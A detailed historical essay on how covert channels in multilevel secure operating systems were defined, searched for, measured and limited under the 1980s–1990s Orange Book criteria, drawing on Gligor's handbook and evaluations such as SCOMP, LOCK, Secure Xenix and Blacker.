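Class A1 required the same security features as B3 but stronger evidence, especially a formal specification and a formal search for covert channels. The department still accepted informal methods for identifying timing channels, which most specifications left out, and expected future classes "beyond A1" to address them more fully.

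### How fast a channel could be

In its guideline on covert channels, the Department of Defense accepted that developers had to balance limiting a channel's bandwidth against preserving the system's performance. It intended the guideline to give them an idea of how high a "high" bandwidth was.

The department set the limit at 100 bits per second because many computer terminals ran at about that rate. It did not seem appropriate to the department to call a system secure if secrets could leak as fast as a common device normally produced output. Mullen's two processes, which exchanged text at about the speed of a teletype, would have been close to this limit. The file lock described earlier, operated ten times a second, would have been well below it.

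The department considered covert channels slower than 1 bit per second acceptable in most applications, because every multilevel system had some slow channels deeply ingrained in its design and reducing their bandwidth could be very expensive. It recognized that eliminating all channels of 1 bit per second or more might make some systems too slow, but administrators could still audit their use and act on any significant leak. It therefore recommended that the TCB be able, wherever possible, to audit any channel that might exceed 0.1 bits per second.

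Gligor's 1993 handbook restated this guideline in a way that changed it. The following table compares the two versions:

| Bandwidth in bits per second | Department of Defense (1985) | Gligor |
|---|---|---|
| Over 100 | "High"; a multilevel system should not contain such channels | Eliminate where possible, or else reduce to 1 or less where possible; audit |
| 1 to 100 | Eliminating all such channels may be impractical; provide auditing where possible | The same treatment as for channels over 100 |
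| 0.1 to 1 | Acceptable in most applications; provide auditing where possible | Eliminate where possible; audit |
| Below 0.1 | Acceptable in most applications | No action |

The 1993 version omits the threshold of 100 bits per second and gives the threshold of 0.1 a second function. In the 1985 text, 0.1 bits per second was only the rate above which the system should be able to audit a channel. In Gligor's paraphrase, it was also the rate above which developers should try to remove the channel. A vendor with a channel of 0.5 bits per second could regard it as acceptable under the 1985 text, subject to auditing, but would have had to consider eliminating it under the 1993 version. The handbook warned that it might not contain the current policy on bandwidth and told readers to ask the center.

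Some of the figures were better justified than others. Terminal speed explains where the 100 came from, but it has no connection with the value of the information. If manufacturers had doubled the speed of terminals, the same reasoning would have permitted channels twice as fast, even though the secrets on the machine would have been just as sensitive. The cost of removing slow channels explains why there should be a lower limit, but not why it should be 1. The department's argument for auditing would have supported a threshold of 0.05 or 0.5 just as well as 0.1. Gligor conceded that no specific policy justified the limits of 0.1 and 1.

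He gave two examples to show why one set of numbers could not suit every system. The first was a system for processing classified satellite images, such as pictures of crops in certain countries. Each image has 512 × 512 picture elements of 8 bits each:

512 × 512 × 8 = 2,097,152 bits

A covert channel of 10,000 bits per second, a hundred times the rate that the department called high, would take about 210 seconds to leak one image from the system. Gligor rounded this to 200 seconds, which would let a spy obtain 18 images in an hour, or less than 0.2 percent of a collection of 10,000. He judged this threat negligible because the channel would have to run for a long time to leak much of the collection, and an audit would very probably detect it. He thought even a channel this fast might need no countermeasures in such a setting.

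That conclusion holds only if the images have roughly equal and modest value. If a few were much more sensitive than the rest, a Trojan horse could send those first and would need only a few minutes. Gligor did acknowledge that information about the source of the images might have a higher classification, and that trusted software might have to process it separately.

His second example was a system that generates 64-bit encryption keys, each of which stays in use for a login session of eight hours. The application has to hold the key in unencrypted form while it uses it. Through a channel of only 0.1 bits per second, a Trojan horse could send the whole key in:

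64 ÷ 0.1 = 640 seconds

This is less than 11 minutes, so the key would be exposed for most of its life. A later review of the audit would probably come too late, and the key's short period of use would make the leak harder to notice. A slightly slower channel, at 0.09 bits per second, would leak the key in about 12 minutes but require no action under Gligor's paraphrase of the guideline. He suggested a limit of 0.002 bits per second for this application, at which a key would take nearly nine hours to leak.

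The rates that Gligor was willing to accept in the two cases differ by a factor of five million. Other circumstances could also matter. He thought channels of 1,000 to 10,000 bits per second might be acceptable on a B2 system that held only Secret and Top Secret data, if nothing could leak below Secret. The same rates might be unacceptable on an A1 system with a wider range of classifications. A channel that depended on processor scheduling might have a high theoretical maximum rate but be difficult to use, because other programs created noise and the spy could not control the scheduler.

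Gligor concluded that the limits should be set by analyzing the threat to each system where it was used. Evaluators rated products before they knew who would buy them, so they could not do that analysis without inventing a typical customer. His handbook therefore left the limits to each installation's accreditors. The guideline's fixed numbers still gave designers a target, and reviewers of the first draft had asked for such guidance, but a vendor whose product met the numbers could not assume it was safe for every purpose.

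### Proof of the design and the end of class A2

Nibaldi had planned for formal proof to cover more of the system at each of her top levels. At Level 4, the developer would prove that a detailed specification satisfied an approved model of security. Level 5 would extend the proof to the source code, the program as written. Level 6 would also require analysis of the object code, the machine instructions that a compiler produces from the source. She did not expect hardware verification at that level to be feasible in the 1980s.

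Even verifying source code was difficult. Walker said in 1980 that the spread of trusted systems depended more on progress in verification than on any other activity, and he made it the main technology his program supported. One of the few projects to finish was the Encrypted Packet Interface, a program of more than 4,000 lines. Its developers used Gypsy, a verification system from the University of Texas at Austin. According to an estimate based on that project, a highly trained specialist could produce perhaps two to six verified lines of code per working day. At that rate, 4,000 lines would take one person between about 670 and 2,000 working days, and the security kernels that vendors were considering were much larger. By the same estimate, there were probably fewer than 200 such specialists.

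Larger projects had not completed their proofs. A team at the University of California, Los Angeles, verified 35 to 40 percent of a kernel for a secure version of Unix and believed it could finish with sufficient resources, but it never did. SRI began work on the Provably Secure Operating System in 1973. In 1980, its developers suggested that the initials PSOS might stand for "potentially secure operating system", since they had designed it so that someone might one day prove it correct.

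The Orange Book was at first meant to include a class for code proof, A2 (Verified Implementation). This class would have required a formal, machine-checkable demonstration that the finished software conformed to its verified specification. Developers would also have had to consider whether the compiler and the hardware could be trusted. The Blue Book described the class as well beyond the state of the art for practical systems.

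A2 remained in the drafts until January 1983. Schaefer explains that the drafters removed it because they could not sensibly define a class that nobody could achieve and that they would have to redefine if the technology ever became practical. They replaced it with a short discussion of what might lie beyond A1, including proof down to the source code and development by people with security clearances. The department noted there that code proofs had succeeded only when the lowest-level specification closely matched the program. Some people expected the center to restore A2 later, but it never did.

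Proof at A1 therefore applied to the design. The vendor had to write a formal model of the security policy and prove that the model was consistent. It then had to show that the formal top-level specification agreed with the model, using formal techniques wherever suitable tools existed. The vendor could check the program against the specification informally, by matching each element of the specification to the source code that implemented it, by hand if necessary.

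A formal covert channel analysis could therefore miss channels in code that the specification left out. The requirements partly addressed this by requiring vendors to describe internal mechanisms missing from the specification, such as the hardware that maps memory addresses. Vendors did not have to prove that those mechanisms carried no signals.

Robert Boyer and J Strother Moore, who had created a theorem prover that SRI used in its early security work, thought it indefensible to prove only a system's design. In 1985, in a passage that MacKenzie and Pottinger quote, they called the practice a "travesty of mathematical proof". They objected especially to projects in which one team wrote the program while an unrelated team wrote and checked the formal specification. They argued that nobody should trust such a program until someone had shown that it implemented the verified design. They were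 unimpressed by the defense that the exercise at least gave the government better documentation.

Peter Neumann, who had worked on PSOS at SRI, considered design proof a sensible use of limited effort. He thought nobody could prove a system correct from the hardware to the applications, because the vendor would be three or four versions ahead by the time the evaluation ended, and that proofs about the code were irrelevant if the specification was wrong. He expected "the immediate pay-off" to come from showing that a design was no good, and regarded verification as a way of finding flaws.

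Boyer and Moore's argument is hard to answer as a criticism of what a buyer could learn from an A1 rating, because the buyer would run the program, which was linked to the proof only by an informal comparison. Neumann's argument is stronger as a case for doing the work at all, since a failed proof can lead an analyst to a covert channel while the designers still have time to change the system. However, his point about new versions counts against both kinds of proof, because a change to the interface also outdates the old specification.

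The benefit that Neumann described also depends on designers using the results. If a separate team writes the specification while programmers are already building the system, a design flaw may surface too late to fix easily. MacKenzie and Pottinger found that the early A1 projects tended to separate verification from construction, which they attributed to the time and specialized skills that formal proof required.

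## How vendors and evaluators searched for channels, 1984–1993

Under the Orange Book, the vendor searched its own product for covert channels and submitted a written analysis with its security model, specifications and test results. A team from the National Computer Security Center, supported by contractors from Mitre and the Aerospace Corporation, then judged whether the search was thorough. For products at B2 and above, the team also compared the source code with the specification, and at A1 it reviewed the proofs.

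Gligor wanted searches to be repeatable so that evaluators could try the vendor's method on test cases they chose themselves. A search with no written method was therefore unacceptable, however many channels it found. Repeating a search can expose careless work but is less likely to expose a weakness in the method, because two teams that apply the same method to the same text will tend to overlook the same things.

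Few people were qualified to evaluate products. Schaefer, who became the center's chief scientist in 1982, recalls that many experienced developers preferred building products to reviewing other people's. The center hired recent graduates and trained them, and vendors complained that some evaluators knew less than the developers they were assessing. When evaluators asked the people who had written the criteria what a phrase meant, they often got conflicting answers. The center then began to issue written interpretations, which it treated like case law. Each took weeks, months or even years, and until it was settled the evaluators could not tell the vendor what to do.

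Honeywell's Multics, a candidate for B2, and its SCOMP system, a candidate for A1, both suffered from this. Schaefer says the evaluations uncovered technical problems, which led to corrections, but that the teams lost much time over vague wording. He also pressed the center's management to break a stalemate in one A1 and one B2 evaluation. The evaluators had little guidance on when they had checked enough, while the vendors needed either some revenue from the product or a reason to disband the development team.

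The *Final Evaluation Report Honeywell Multics MR11.0* (1986) lists Gligor among its contributors, along with Ann Marie Claybrook, who had earlier argued against fixed levels. It covers the machine's hardware protection as well as its software.

### SCOMP and its 68 unproved formulas

SCOMP, the Secure Communications Processor, combined special hardware with an operating system. According to Benzel's *Analysis of a Kernel Verification* (1984), it was the first system to be evaluated against the A1 requirements for formal specification and verification. The Department of Defense Computer Security Center's *Secure Communications Processor STOP Release 2.1* records that Honeywell requested the evaluation between July and September 1982. This was about a year before the final criteria appeared, so the work began while the requirements were still changing. SCOMP received its rating in 1985, and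 the same report records that it satisfied every A1 requirement.

SCOMP's kernel had about 10,000 lines of Pascal, and the trusted software outside the kernel had about 10,000 lines of C. Analysts looked for channels by running Feiertag's flow tool on the formal specification.

The analysis left 68 formulas unproved. Gligor, drawing on accounts by Benzel and Millen, reports that 14 of the flows they represented caused covert channels. The other 54, about four in five, were false illegal flows. A tool called Ina Flow did worse on the twenty-line test program mentioned earlier, where 116 of the 117 flows it reported were false.

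These figures show that false alarms were common, but they do not give a reliable error rate for flow analysis, because one comes from the specification of a real kernel and the other from a tiny program, and the analysts used different tools. The 14 are flows, and several flows can belong to one channel if different commands read or change the same variable. The count also excludes channels in code or hardware that the specification left out.

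A specialist could reasonably examine 68 formulas, but the verification as a whole was not easy. Benzel, quoted by MacKenzie and Pottinger, later described the tools as slow, hard to use and unable to process a complex specification completely. In many places analysts had to resort to "tedious hand analysis".

The method also did not work for some of SCOMP's trusted software. Every multilevel system has processes, such as a scheduler, that allocate resources among all the levels. Schaefer points out that a Trojan horse can use such a process to send signals even when the process meets its specification. He says that, in both SCOMP and KVM/370, this made it impossible to verify these processes directly against the rules of flow analysis.

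### Why a legal flow can look illegal

The false alarms arose as in the earlier `read` example, because the tools did not take account of access checks in the code. Gligor gives another case, an invented fragment of code for `msgget`, a command in Secure Xenix, a version of Unix with mandatory access control. Programs use `msgget` to obtain a message queue, through which they can exchange data. In simplified form, the fragment does the following:

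1. If the queue is already in use, return an error.
2. Check whether the caller may write to the queue, and stop if not.
3. Mark the queue as in use, and store the caller's permission settings in a variable called `mode`.
4. Check whether the caller may read the queue, and stop if not.
5. Return the queue's identifier to the caller.

Information flows from the caller's settings into `mode` at step 3. It also flows from `mode` to the identifier at step 5, because the value of `mode` determines whether the command reaches that step. A flow tool combines the two and asks for a proof that:

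level(identifier) ≥ level(`mode`) ≥ level(settings)

Different processes can call `msgget`, so the tool must cover the case where a Secret process supplies the settings and an Unclassified process receives the identifier. The formula then requires Unclassified to dominate Secret, so the proof fails and the tool reports an illegal flow.

The checks at steps 2 and 4 prevent this. The Secret process may write to the queue only if the queue's label dominates Secret. The Unclassified process may read the queue only if Unclassified dominates the queue's label. No label can satisfy both conditions, so at least one process will always fail its check.

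An analyst could not rule out the whole command after dismissing this flow, because Gligor also lists `msgget` in a real resource-exhaustion channel, in which one process uses up the message queue identifiers and another finds out whether any are left. Analysts therefore had to judge each flow separately, even when several passed through the same few lines of code.

### Searching the source code of Secure Xenix

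Analysts can avoid false alarms by leaving the labels until last. A method of this kind, published in 1990, was applied to the source code of Secure Xenix. The analysts first worked out which internal variables each command could read or change, then traced the pointers and followed the flows from one variable to another. They applied the access rules only after they knew which files, queues or other labeled objects lay along each flow, so they did not have to guess at a fixed label for a variable such as `mode`.

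This search took two programmer-years of highly skilled work. It showed the analysts exactly where in the code a command changed or revealed a shared variable, which they could not have learned from the top-level specification. Developers needed to know those places to insert access checks, record the use of a channel or slow it down.

Gligor and a colleague also described a tool in 1990 that automated much of the analysis. Because it took account of the access checks in the code, it did not report false flows like the one in `msgget`. Part of the tool might have to change for each new system, because systems enforce the access rules in different ways. A person still had to decide which of the remaining flows an attacker could use. Gligor did not consider this very laborious, since a system typically has several orders of magnitude fewer potential channels than flows.

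The figure of two programmer-years is a useful indication of how much work a thorough search could take, although it comes from a single system. The search also covered only one version of the code. When programmers changed a command, someone had to work out whether the change had opened a new channel.

### LOCK and the use of noninterference

Honeywell tried another approach in its LOCK (Logical Coprocessing Kernel) project, which put the reference monitor in separate hardware meant to fit into various host computers. MacKenzie and Pottinger describe LOCK as the first real system whose developers used noninterference, the requirement that one user's inputs not affect what another can observe. This requirement applies to covert channels as well as ordinary access, so the search for channels became part of the main security proof.

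The groundwork came from LOCK's predecessor, the Secure Ada Target, which drew on SRI's design for PSOS. In *An Experience Using Two Covert Channel Analysis Techniques on a Real System*, Haigh, Kemmerer and colleagues (1987) applied both noninterference and Kemmerer's shared resource matrix to the Secure Ada Target's high-level design. For both analyses, they used the same formal description, written in the language of the Gypsy verification system. Most analysts used only one method on a given system, which makes it hard to tell whether a difference in results comes from the method or the system.

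Gligor reports that noninterference analysis revealed covert channels in LOCK. He also says the work with Gypsy showed that a real operating system does not quite achieve noninterference. The developers then had to decide what to do about the exceptions. MacKenzie and Pottinger quote a British specialist, C. T. Sennett, who complained that such a strict definition "exacerbated the conflict between security and functionality".

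Sennett's complaint is a stronger objection to requiring noninterference for approval than to using it to search for channels. The Orange Book allowed some channels to remain, so a failed proof did not have to disqualify a product. The vendor could use the failure to find a channel that needed an explanation.

### From a potential channel to a working one

A flow that breaks the rules may still be useless to a spy, so the analyst still had to find a sequence of actions that would use it to send a bit, as in the last step of Kemmerer's method. Gligor calls this sequence a scenario of use, and counts a potential channel as real only if it has one.

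The earlier examples, the routine shared by `read` and `write` and the counters changed by `fork`, showed two reasons why a scenario may not exist. A third is that a command's effect can depend on the state of the system. The Unix command `creat` creates a file or, if a file of that name already exists, empties it. Emptying a file frees the disk blocks it used. Creating a new file leaves the number of free blocks unchanged but uses one inode, the record in which Unix keeps information about a file.

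A program can read the numbers of free blocks and free inodes with the `ustat` command. Gligor calls this an event-count channel because the sender changes how much of a shared resource is free without having to use it all up. To send a 1 through the number of free blocks, a Secret process can call `creat` on a file that contains data. If the file does not exist, the call changes the number of free inodes but not the number of free blocks. The sender therefore has to prepare a file containing data before sending each 1.

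Whether a command can be used to signal also depends on the arguments supplied with it. The Xenix command `chsize` can shrink or extend a file. Shrinking the file frees disk blocks, but extending it changes only the recorded size, so only a call that shrinks the file can signal through the number of free blocks. An analyst who noted only that `chsize` "changes file storage" might assume that both kinds of call could signal this way.

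Vendors had to construct a scenario before they could measure a channel's speed, because the scenario also reveals the supporting steps that the channel needs. When an analyst finds no scenario, it is sometimes possible to show that a condition in the code will never be true, and the potential channel can then safely come off the list. In other cases, the analyst has simply failed to think of a way to use the channel, and a more inventive attacker might succeed. Vendors had a reason to stop looking, because each real channel added to the work of measurement, auditing and explanation. The evaluators' own test cases provided some protection against vendors stopping too soon.

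### What the manuals and specifications left out

The results of a search also depended on whether the analysts read the system's reference manuals, its top-level specification or its source code.

Manuals were the easiest source to obtain because every product already had them. But they left out internal details, and they appeared only once the system was finished, when it might be too late to remove a feature that created a channel. Gligor thought an analyst with only manuals would have to rely largely on guesswork and comparisons with other systems.

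To show how much an analysis based on manuals could miss, he took three internal variables from the Xenix file system: a file's `mode`, its lock and the table of open files. He built a shared resource matrix from the manuals and compared it with the automated tool's results on the Secure Xenix source code. The matrix from the manuals omitted about half of the relevant commands for `mode` and a third of those for the file table. Even for commands that he had connected with the three variables, more than half of the entries marking a read or a change came only from the code.

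The comparison was small, and Gligor had helped to create the tool that came out ahead. An analyst can also leave commands out of a matrix without missing a channel, because one command that changes a variable and one that reads it are enough to show that the variable needs attention. But if the missing commands include the fastest way to use the channel, the vendor would underestimate its speed. The vendor might also fail to record some uses of the channel.

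Flow tools could not analyze the prose specifications required at B2 and B3, which was a serious weakness. A vendor who wanted to use the tools had to apply them to the source code instead, which the criteria did not require.

A1 vendors had a formal specification, which usually gave more relevant detail than a manual and was available while they could still change the design. But having the specification did not guarantee a complete search of the finished system. SCOMP's developers informally compared its specification with its code. Gligor calls the comparison thorough, and the only significant one of its kind that anyone had reported for an implemented system. It showed that a significant amount of the code, including auditing and debugging routines, had no counterpart in the specification.

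The specification could also diverge from the program during development. Clark Weissman of the System Development Corporation (SDC) described his company's early experience to Pottinger in 1993. On projects such as Autodin II, a military communications network, programmers could not follow the formal specifications, so the company assigned mathematicians to write them. The two groups worked at the same time, and the programmers finished first. Nobody updated the prose specification as the code departed from the design, and the mathematicians ended up deriving the formal specification from the finished code.

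Weissman called deriving the specification from the code "a terrible form of 'reverse engineering.'" It defeated the purpose of checking the design before building it. A specification taken from the code might still be more informative to someone looking for covert channels in the finished product than one describing a design the programmers had abandoned. But any channel it revealed would by then be expensive to remove.

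SDC did better with Blacker, a set of devices to protect the Defense Data Network, which it began in 1984. It taught the programmers the formal notation and trained the mathematicians in the programming methods. The mathematicians also had to check the design documents and later the code, and Weissman says that their many hours of reading uncovered problems early. On average, they wrote and proved each specification about three times before they found a level of detail that was informative but still provable. Blacker received its A1 rating in 1991, after five years of evaluation.

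Not every project brought the two groups together. Digital Equipment's security kernel for its VAX computers had nearly 50,000 executable statements. The company never finished a complete formal specification, which would have been more than 12,000 lines long. Steven Lipner, one of the people responsible for the project, had earlier written about the confinement problem at Mitre. He later said that the project had not achieved an ideal link between verification and development.

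### The endorsed tools

For an A1 rating, a vendor had to use a verification system that the center had endorsed. By the mid-1980s there were three:

- **Gypsy**, from the University of Texas at Austin, was the system used for the Secure Ada Target.
- **The Hierarchical Development Methodology (HDM)** came from SRI, where it had grown out of the work on PSOS. Feiertag's flow tool, which the SCOMP analysts used, belonged to this family.
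- **The Formal Development Methodology (FDM)** came from SDC. Its specification language was Ina Jo, and Ina Flow was its tool for finding illegal flows.

Endorsement gave evaluators a small set of tools to learn and spared them from deciding in each evaluation whether to trust an unfamiliar theorem prover. It also burdened the tools' developers, who had to put considerable effort into converting the tools to run on Multics, which the center used. The tools also became subject to export controls. As a result, MacKenzie and Pottinger note, the government classed some theorem provers, which were mainly of academic interest, as auxiliary military equipment.

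Stephen Walker, who had done more than anyone to set up the program, thought these policies had stifled the technology. In a 1993 interview with Pottinger, he complained that the center had made everyone move to Multics just as the rest of the computing world was turning to stand-alone machines. The developers spent their energy on the conversion, and the center then restricted who could see or use the results. Walker said that the center had not advanced the technology and that "they basically submerged it". He compared the tools to great oak trees being slowly strangled by vines, and recalled warning managers at the National Security Agency (NSA) that their staff would kill some of these technologies.

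The state of the tools at the time lends some support to Walker's view. In 1993, Gligor noted that no tool could build a shared resource matrix from source code or apply noninterference to a large system. These were hard problems, however, and the tools might have progressed slowly under any policy. Government money had also paid for much of their development. SDC's methods improved considerably between Autodin II and Blacker, which suggests that the center's rules did not stop all progress. Walker's argument is most convincing about the conversion to Multics, which took up specialists' time without making the tools better at finding channels.

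### Covert channel or ordinary flaw?

After finding a leak, the vendor and the evaluators still had to agree whether it was a covert channel or a flaw in how the product enforced its access rules. At B2 and above, a covert channel could remain in the product if the vendor handled it properly. B1 required mandatory access control but no covert channel analysis, so a B1 vendor could ignore a covert channel. But the vendor could have to change its product if the leak was classed as an enforcement flaw, because a B1 product was supposed to enforce those rules.

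The Orange Book's definition did not separate covert channels from ordinary programming errors, which can also let information pass in violation of the security policy. Gligor considered the distinction unresolved and said that covert channels are fundamentally flaws in how a system carries out its policy, though sometimes unavoidable.

A multilevel version of Unix can contain a covert channel even though it bans processes from writing to a lower level. On such a system, a Secret directory may sit inside an Unclassified one. Removing the inner directory alters the outer one, so the ban prevents a Secret process from removing it. An Unclassified process may remove it, but only if it is empty. As Gligor explains, this allows the Secret process to send a 1 by putting a file in the directory, or a 0 by leaving it empty. The Unclassified process reads the bit by trying to remove the directory.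 The two processes can use a directory that no other process touches, so the channel has no noise.

One could describe this as a mistake in the design of the command. Multics allowed users to remove a directory together with its contents, and so did not have the channel. But existing Unix programs might depend on the refusal, and changing the command could break them. Gligor proposed three categories to deal with such cases:

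- **Fundamental channels** appear in every operating system, however its designers carry out the policy. Competition between processors for a shared bus is an example.
- **Specific channels** result from the way a particular system carries out the policy, but there is evidence to justify leaving them in. The Unix directory channel belongs here because of the need for compatibility.
- **Unjustifiable channels** also result from a particular system's design, but nothing justifies them.

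He suggested that B1 vendors should not have to deal with fundamental channels, but should have to eliminate unjustifiable ones and treat specific channels under the same policies as vendors at B2 and above.

The proposal would have given evaluators a reason to reject an obvious error that a vendor had labeled a covert channel. Where they drew the line between "specific" and "unjustifiable" would still have depended on how much weight they gave to compatibility or performance, and the vendor would usually have supplied the evidence. B1 vendors also did not have to search for covert channels, so they would have had to deal only with those that someone happened to notice, and an industrious vendor might have ended up with more work than a careless one.

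### The official guide of 1993

The center published Gligor's handbook, its first guide devoted to covert channel analysis, in November 1993, when the requirement was ten years old. The working group that supplied much of the handbook's material on examples and tools met from 1989 to 1991, the year Blacker received its rating. SCOMP and Multics had gone through their evaluations years earlier, so the people who did that work had to decide much of what a thorough search involved on their own or with the help of the center's slow interpretations.

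The delay allowed the handbook to take several of its most useful examples from work on SCOMP, LOCK and Secure Xenix, which nobody could have cited in 1983. Millen contributed material on finding channels and estimating their speed. Gligor wrote for designers and evaluators who already knew what covert channels were, and referred newcomers to other publications.

Some of his advice went well beyond the criteria. At B2, he recommended searching the source code as well as the prose specification, since his Xenix comparison had shown how incomplete an informal description could be. At B3, he advised vendors to develop timing channel scenarios that accounted for every independent source of timing in the machine, including the input and output processors. The available methods gave little specific help with this. At A1, he recommended searching the code as well as analyzing the formal specification,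 unless the vendor had already covered the code when comparing it with the specification.

None of this advice was binding. A vendor who followed the advice on source code at B2 might face a search on the scale of the one for Secure Xenix, with few tools and few qualified people to hire.

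## How channels were measured, slowed and audited, 1985–1993

Once analysts had a working scenario for a channel, the vendor had to state the channel's maximum bandwidth. That figure largely determined whether the vendor would try to close the channel, slow it down, make its use auditable or leave it alone. The Orange Book did not prescribe how to calculate this bandwidth.

### Capacity and noise

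Information theory already had a suitable measure, channel capacity. In 1987, Millen's *Covert Channel Capacity* connected it to noninterference. He proved that if High is noninterfering with Low, and High's inputs are independent of everyone else's, no information passes from High to Low. He showed that the converse is false with a machine that stores a single bit. Every user has one command, which flips the bit, and Low tries to work out whether High has flipped it an odd or even number of times.

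If Low knows how often the other users have flipped the bit, each look at the machine reveals one bit of information about High. If the others' total is equally likely to be odd or even, Low learns nothing, although High still interferes with Low by Goguen and Meseguer's definition. In general, if q is the probability that the others' total is even, the capacity in bits per look is:

C = 1 + q log₂ q + (1 − q) log₂ (1 − q)

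For q = 0.9, this gives about 0.53. The same machine can therefore have a capacity anywhere between 0 and 1, depending on what the analyst assumes about the other users.

Gligor told vendors to assume the worst case when measuring a channel's rate, in which the sender and receiver have the machine to themselves. Other processes can reduce the rate by as much as 75 percent, but they may not be active. He also told vendors to ignore the time the sender and receiver spend synchronizing, because an evaluator cannot know how they have arranged to do it.

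### Timing the commands

The vendor next had to time the system calls in the scenario. Many calls might alter or reveal the same variable, so the vendor had to find the fastest ones that would work. For example, `chsize` runs faster when it extends a file than when it shrinks one, but extending a file sends no signal. A vendor who timed `chsize` extending a file would overestimate the channel's bandwidth and might slow the system down more than necessary.

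The total also had to include any calls that prepare the channel for the next bit and the time the processor takes to switch from one process to the other and back. Switching time was hard to measure because every switch changes the conditions of the measurement and other processes may run in between. Gligor suggested repeating the measurement perhaps a hundred thousand times and taking the smallest value.

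Results also varied with the hardware. Two machines that differed only in memory size could give different figures, since the one with less memory would spend more time moving data to and from disk. The vendor therefore had to record the exact configuration so that evaluators could repeat the test.

### A worked example: the inode table

In 1989 Millen published a method for calculating a channel's capacity from these times, and Gligor demonstrated it on Secure Xenix, running on an IBM PS/2 Model 80. One of his examples uses the table where Unix keeps the inodes of files in use. When the table is full, attempts to open another file fail. The sender fills the last place in the table to send a 1 and leaves it free to send a 0. The receiver reads the bit by trying to open a file.

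The time each bit takes depends on the bit before it, because the table may already be in the right state. Most channels of practical interest need only two states, which an analyst can draw as two circles joined by arrows. Each arrow represents one transmitted bit and is labeled with its transmission time. In this example, opening a file takes 12 milliseconds, whether or not the attempt succeeds, and closing one takes 0.2 milliseconds. Each bit also requires two process switches of 3 milliseconds each.

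| Table before | Bit sent | Actions | Time in milliseconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 1 | The sender does nothing; the receiver fails to open a file | 6 + 12 = 18 |
| Full | 0 | The sender closes a file; the receiver opens one and closes it again | 6 + 0.2 + 12 + 0.2 = 18.4 |
| Not full | 0 | The sender does nothing; the receiver opens a file and closes it again | 6 + 12 + 0.2 = 18.2 |
| Not full | 1 | The sender opens a file; the receiver fails to open one | 6 + 12 + 12 = 30 |

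The method counts how many different messages the sender could transmit in a given time. Let F(t) be the number of messages that take exactly t milliseconds if the table is full at the start, and G(t) the number if it is not full. A message that starts from a full table begins either with a 1, which leaves t − 18 milliseconds for the rest, or with a 0, which leaves t − 18.4. The same reasoning applies to the other state, so:

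F(t) = F(t − 18) + G(t − 18.4)

G(t) = G(t − 18.2) + F(t − 30)

Over long periods, both numbers grow exponentially. Substituting F(t) = A·x^t and G(t) = B·x^t gives:

A(1 − x^−18) = B·x^−18.4

B(1 − x^−18.2) = A·x^−30

Multiplying the two equations together removes A and B, and leaves the characteristic equation:

(1 − x^−18)(1 − x^−18.2) = x^−48.4

Its largest solution is x ≈ 1.03356. Choosing one message out of N conveys log₂ N bits, and the number of messages grows by a factor of x every millisecond, so the capacity is:

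C = log₂ x ≈ 0.04763 bits per millisecond, or 47.6 bits per second

If all four arrows took the same time T, the equation would give C = 1/T, or one bit per time T. The method is useful because it also works when the times differ.

The inode table channel therefore fell between the guideline's thresholds of 1 and 100 bits per second. The figure of 12 milliseconds for a failed attempt may be an overestimate, since Gligor himself observed that a call usually returns sooner when it fails. A shorter time would raise the channel's capacity.

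### The shortcut and a misprint

Gligor and a colleague named Tsai had published a simpler formula in 1988:

B = b ÷ (Tr + Ts + 2Tcs)

Here Ts is the average time the sender needs to set the variable, Tr is the average time the receiver needs to read it and prepare for the next bit, and Tcs is the time for one process switch. The factor b depends on how the sender encodes the message and is usually 1. For the inode table, Ts is 3.05 milliseconds and Tr is 12.1, so the formula gives 1,000 ÷ 21.15, or 47.3 bits per second. The denominator is the average of the four times in the table above, so the result is the rate for a sender who uses 0s and 1s equally often.

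The two methods agree closely here because three of the four times are almost the same. They differ more in Gligor's second example, the Unix directory channel. The receiver tries to remove a directory, which holds a file for a 1 and is empty for a 0. A successful removal takes 180 milliseconds, and the receiver needs another 260 to make a new directory. A failed removal takes 3,020 milliseconds because the developers had added a delay to it. Creating a file takes 30 milliseconds and deleting one takes 22. With the process switches included, a 0 takes 446 or 468 milliseconds, and a 1 takes 3,026 or 3,056.

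The average of the four times is 1,749 milliseconds, so the simple formula gives 0.572 bits per second. For the capacity, Gligor's handbook prints 0.512. That cannot be right, because a sender who used 0s and 1s equally often would already achieve 0.572, and the capacity is the maximum over all ways of sending. The characteristic equation is:

(1 − x^−3026)(1 − x^−446) = x^−3524

The handbook gives the correct solution, x ≈ 1.000516, but the base-2 logarithm of x corresponds to 0.744 bits per second. The mistake may come from using the natural logarithm, which would give 0.516.

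A sender can reach the higher rate by using about four 0s for every 1, since a 0 is much quicker to send. All three figures are below 1 bit per second, so the error does not move the channel into a different category of the guideline. But it does change estimates of how long a secret would be safe. A 64-bit key would take 125 seconds to leak at the printed rate and 86 seconds at the correct one.

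Gligor recommended Millen's method because it always gives a channel's maximum bandwidth and requires the analyst to define a realistic scenario. He interpreted the A1 requirement for formal methods as covering the measurement of channels as well as the search for them.

### Partitions, random numbers and delays

A vendor could close some channels completely by giving each security level its own share of a resource, as in the repaired four-slot table. The drawbacks depended on the resource. Gligor reports that Unix could divide the names of message queues and similar objects by level without a significant loss of performance. Separate accounts for each level would also close the channel Lampson had described, which used a customer's bill.

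A shared memory bus is harder to divide, but processes at different security levels can take turns using it. Gligor described a scheduler that lets processes run on different processors at the same time only if they have the same level. If every waiting process has a different level, all the processors but one are idle. He suggested letting administrators turn this mode on only when the threat justified it.

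Randomness was a much more efficient remedy for channels that depend on a predictable sequence. Many systems number new processes consecutively. The receiver creates two processes and checks whether their numbers are adjacent; a gap means the sender has created one in between. Gligor puts the bandwidth of this channel at 10 to 500 bits per second on most systems. Assigning unused numbers at random can make the bandwidth negligible with almost no effect on performance, provided there are enough numbers. Vendors could also run extra processes that changed shared variables at random, but these used processor time that legitimate users needed.

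The usual remedy for channels that rely on exhausting a resource was to delay the error message. Ordinary programs rarely find the inode table full, so a long delay barely affects them, but a spy has to wait through it every time the sender transmits a 1.

A vendor who uses the simple Tsai–Gligor formula to set a delay of this kind may make it too short. Suppose the developers in the inode table example add two seconds to each failed attempt to open a file. The formula then gives 0.98 bits per second, which is just within the acceptable range. The capacity is actually about 2.5 bits per second, because the sender can use mostly 0s and so avoid most of the delays. By Millen's method, the delay would have to be about 6.3 seconds, more than three times as long, to bring the capacity down to 1 bit per second.

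Developers also had to decide where to put the delay. The Unix call `creat` returns the same error whether it has run out of inode space or room in the file table, so code near the user interface cannot determine which channel is in use or how long to wait. Code deeper in the system can distinguish them, but many calls share it, and a delay long enough for the fastest call is longer than the slower ones need. Gligor advised making the delays adjustable, so that administrators could see how much each one slowed the system and change it when they moved to a different machine. He advised against delays for event-count channels, because legitimate programs use the same calls all the time.

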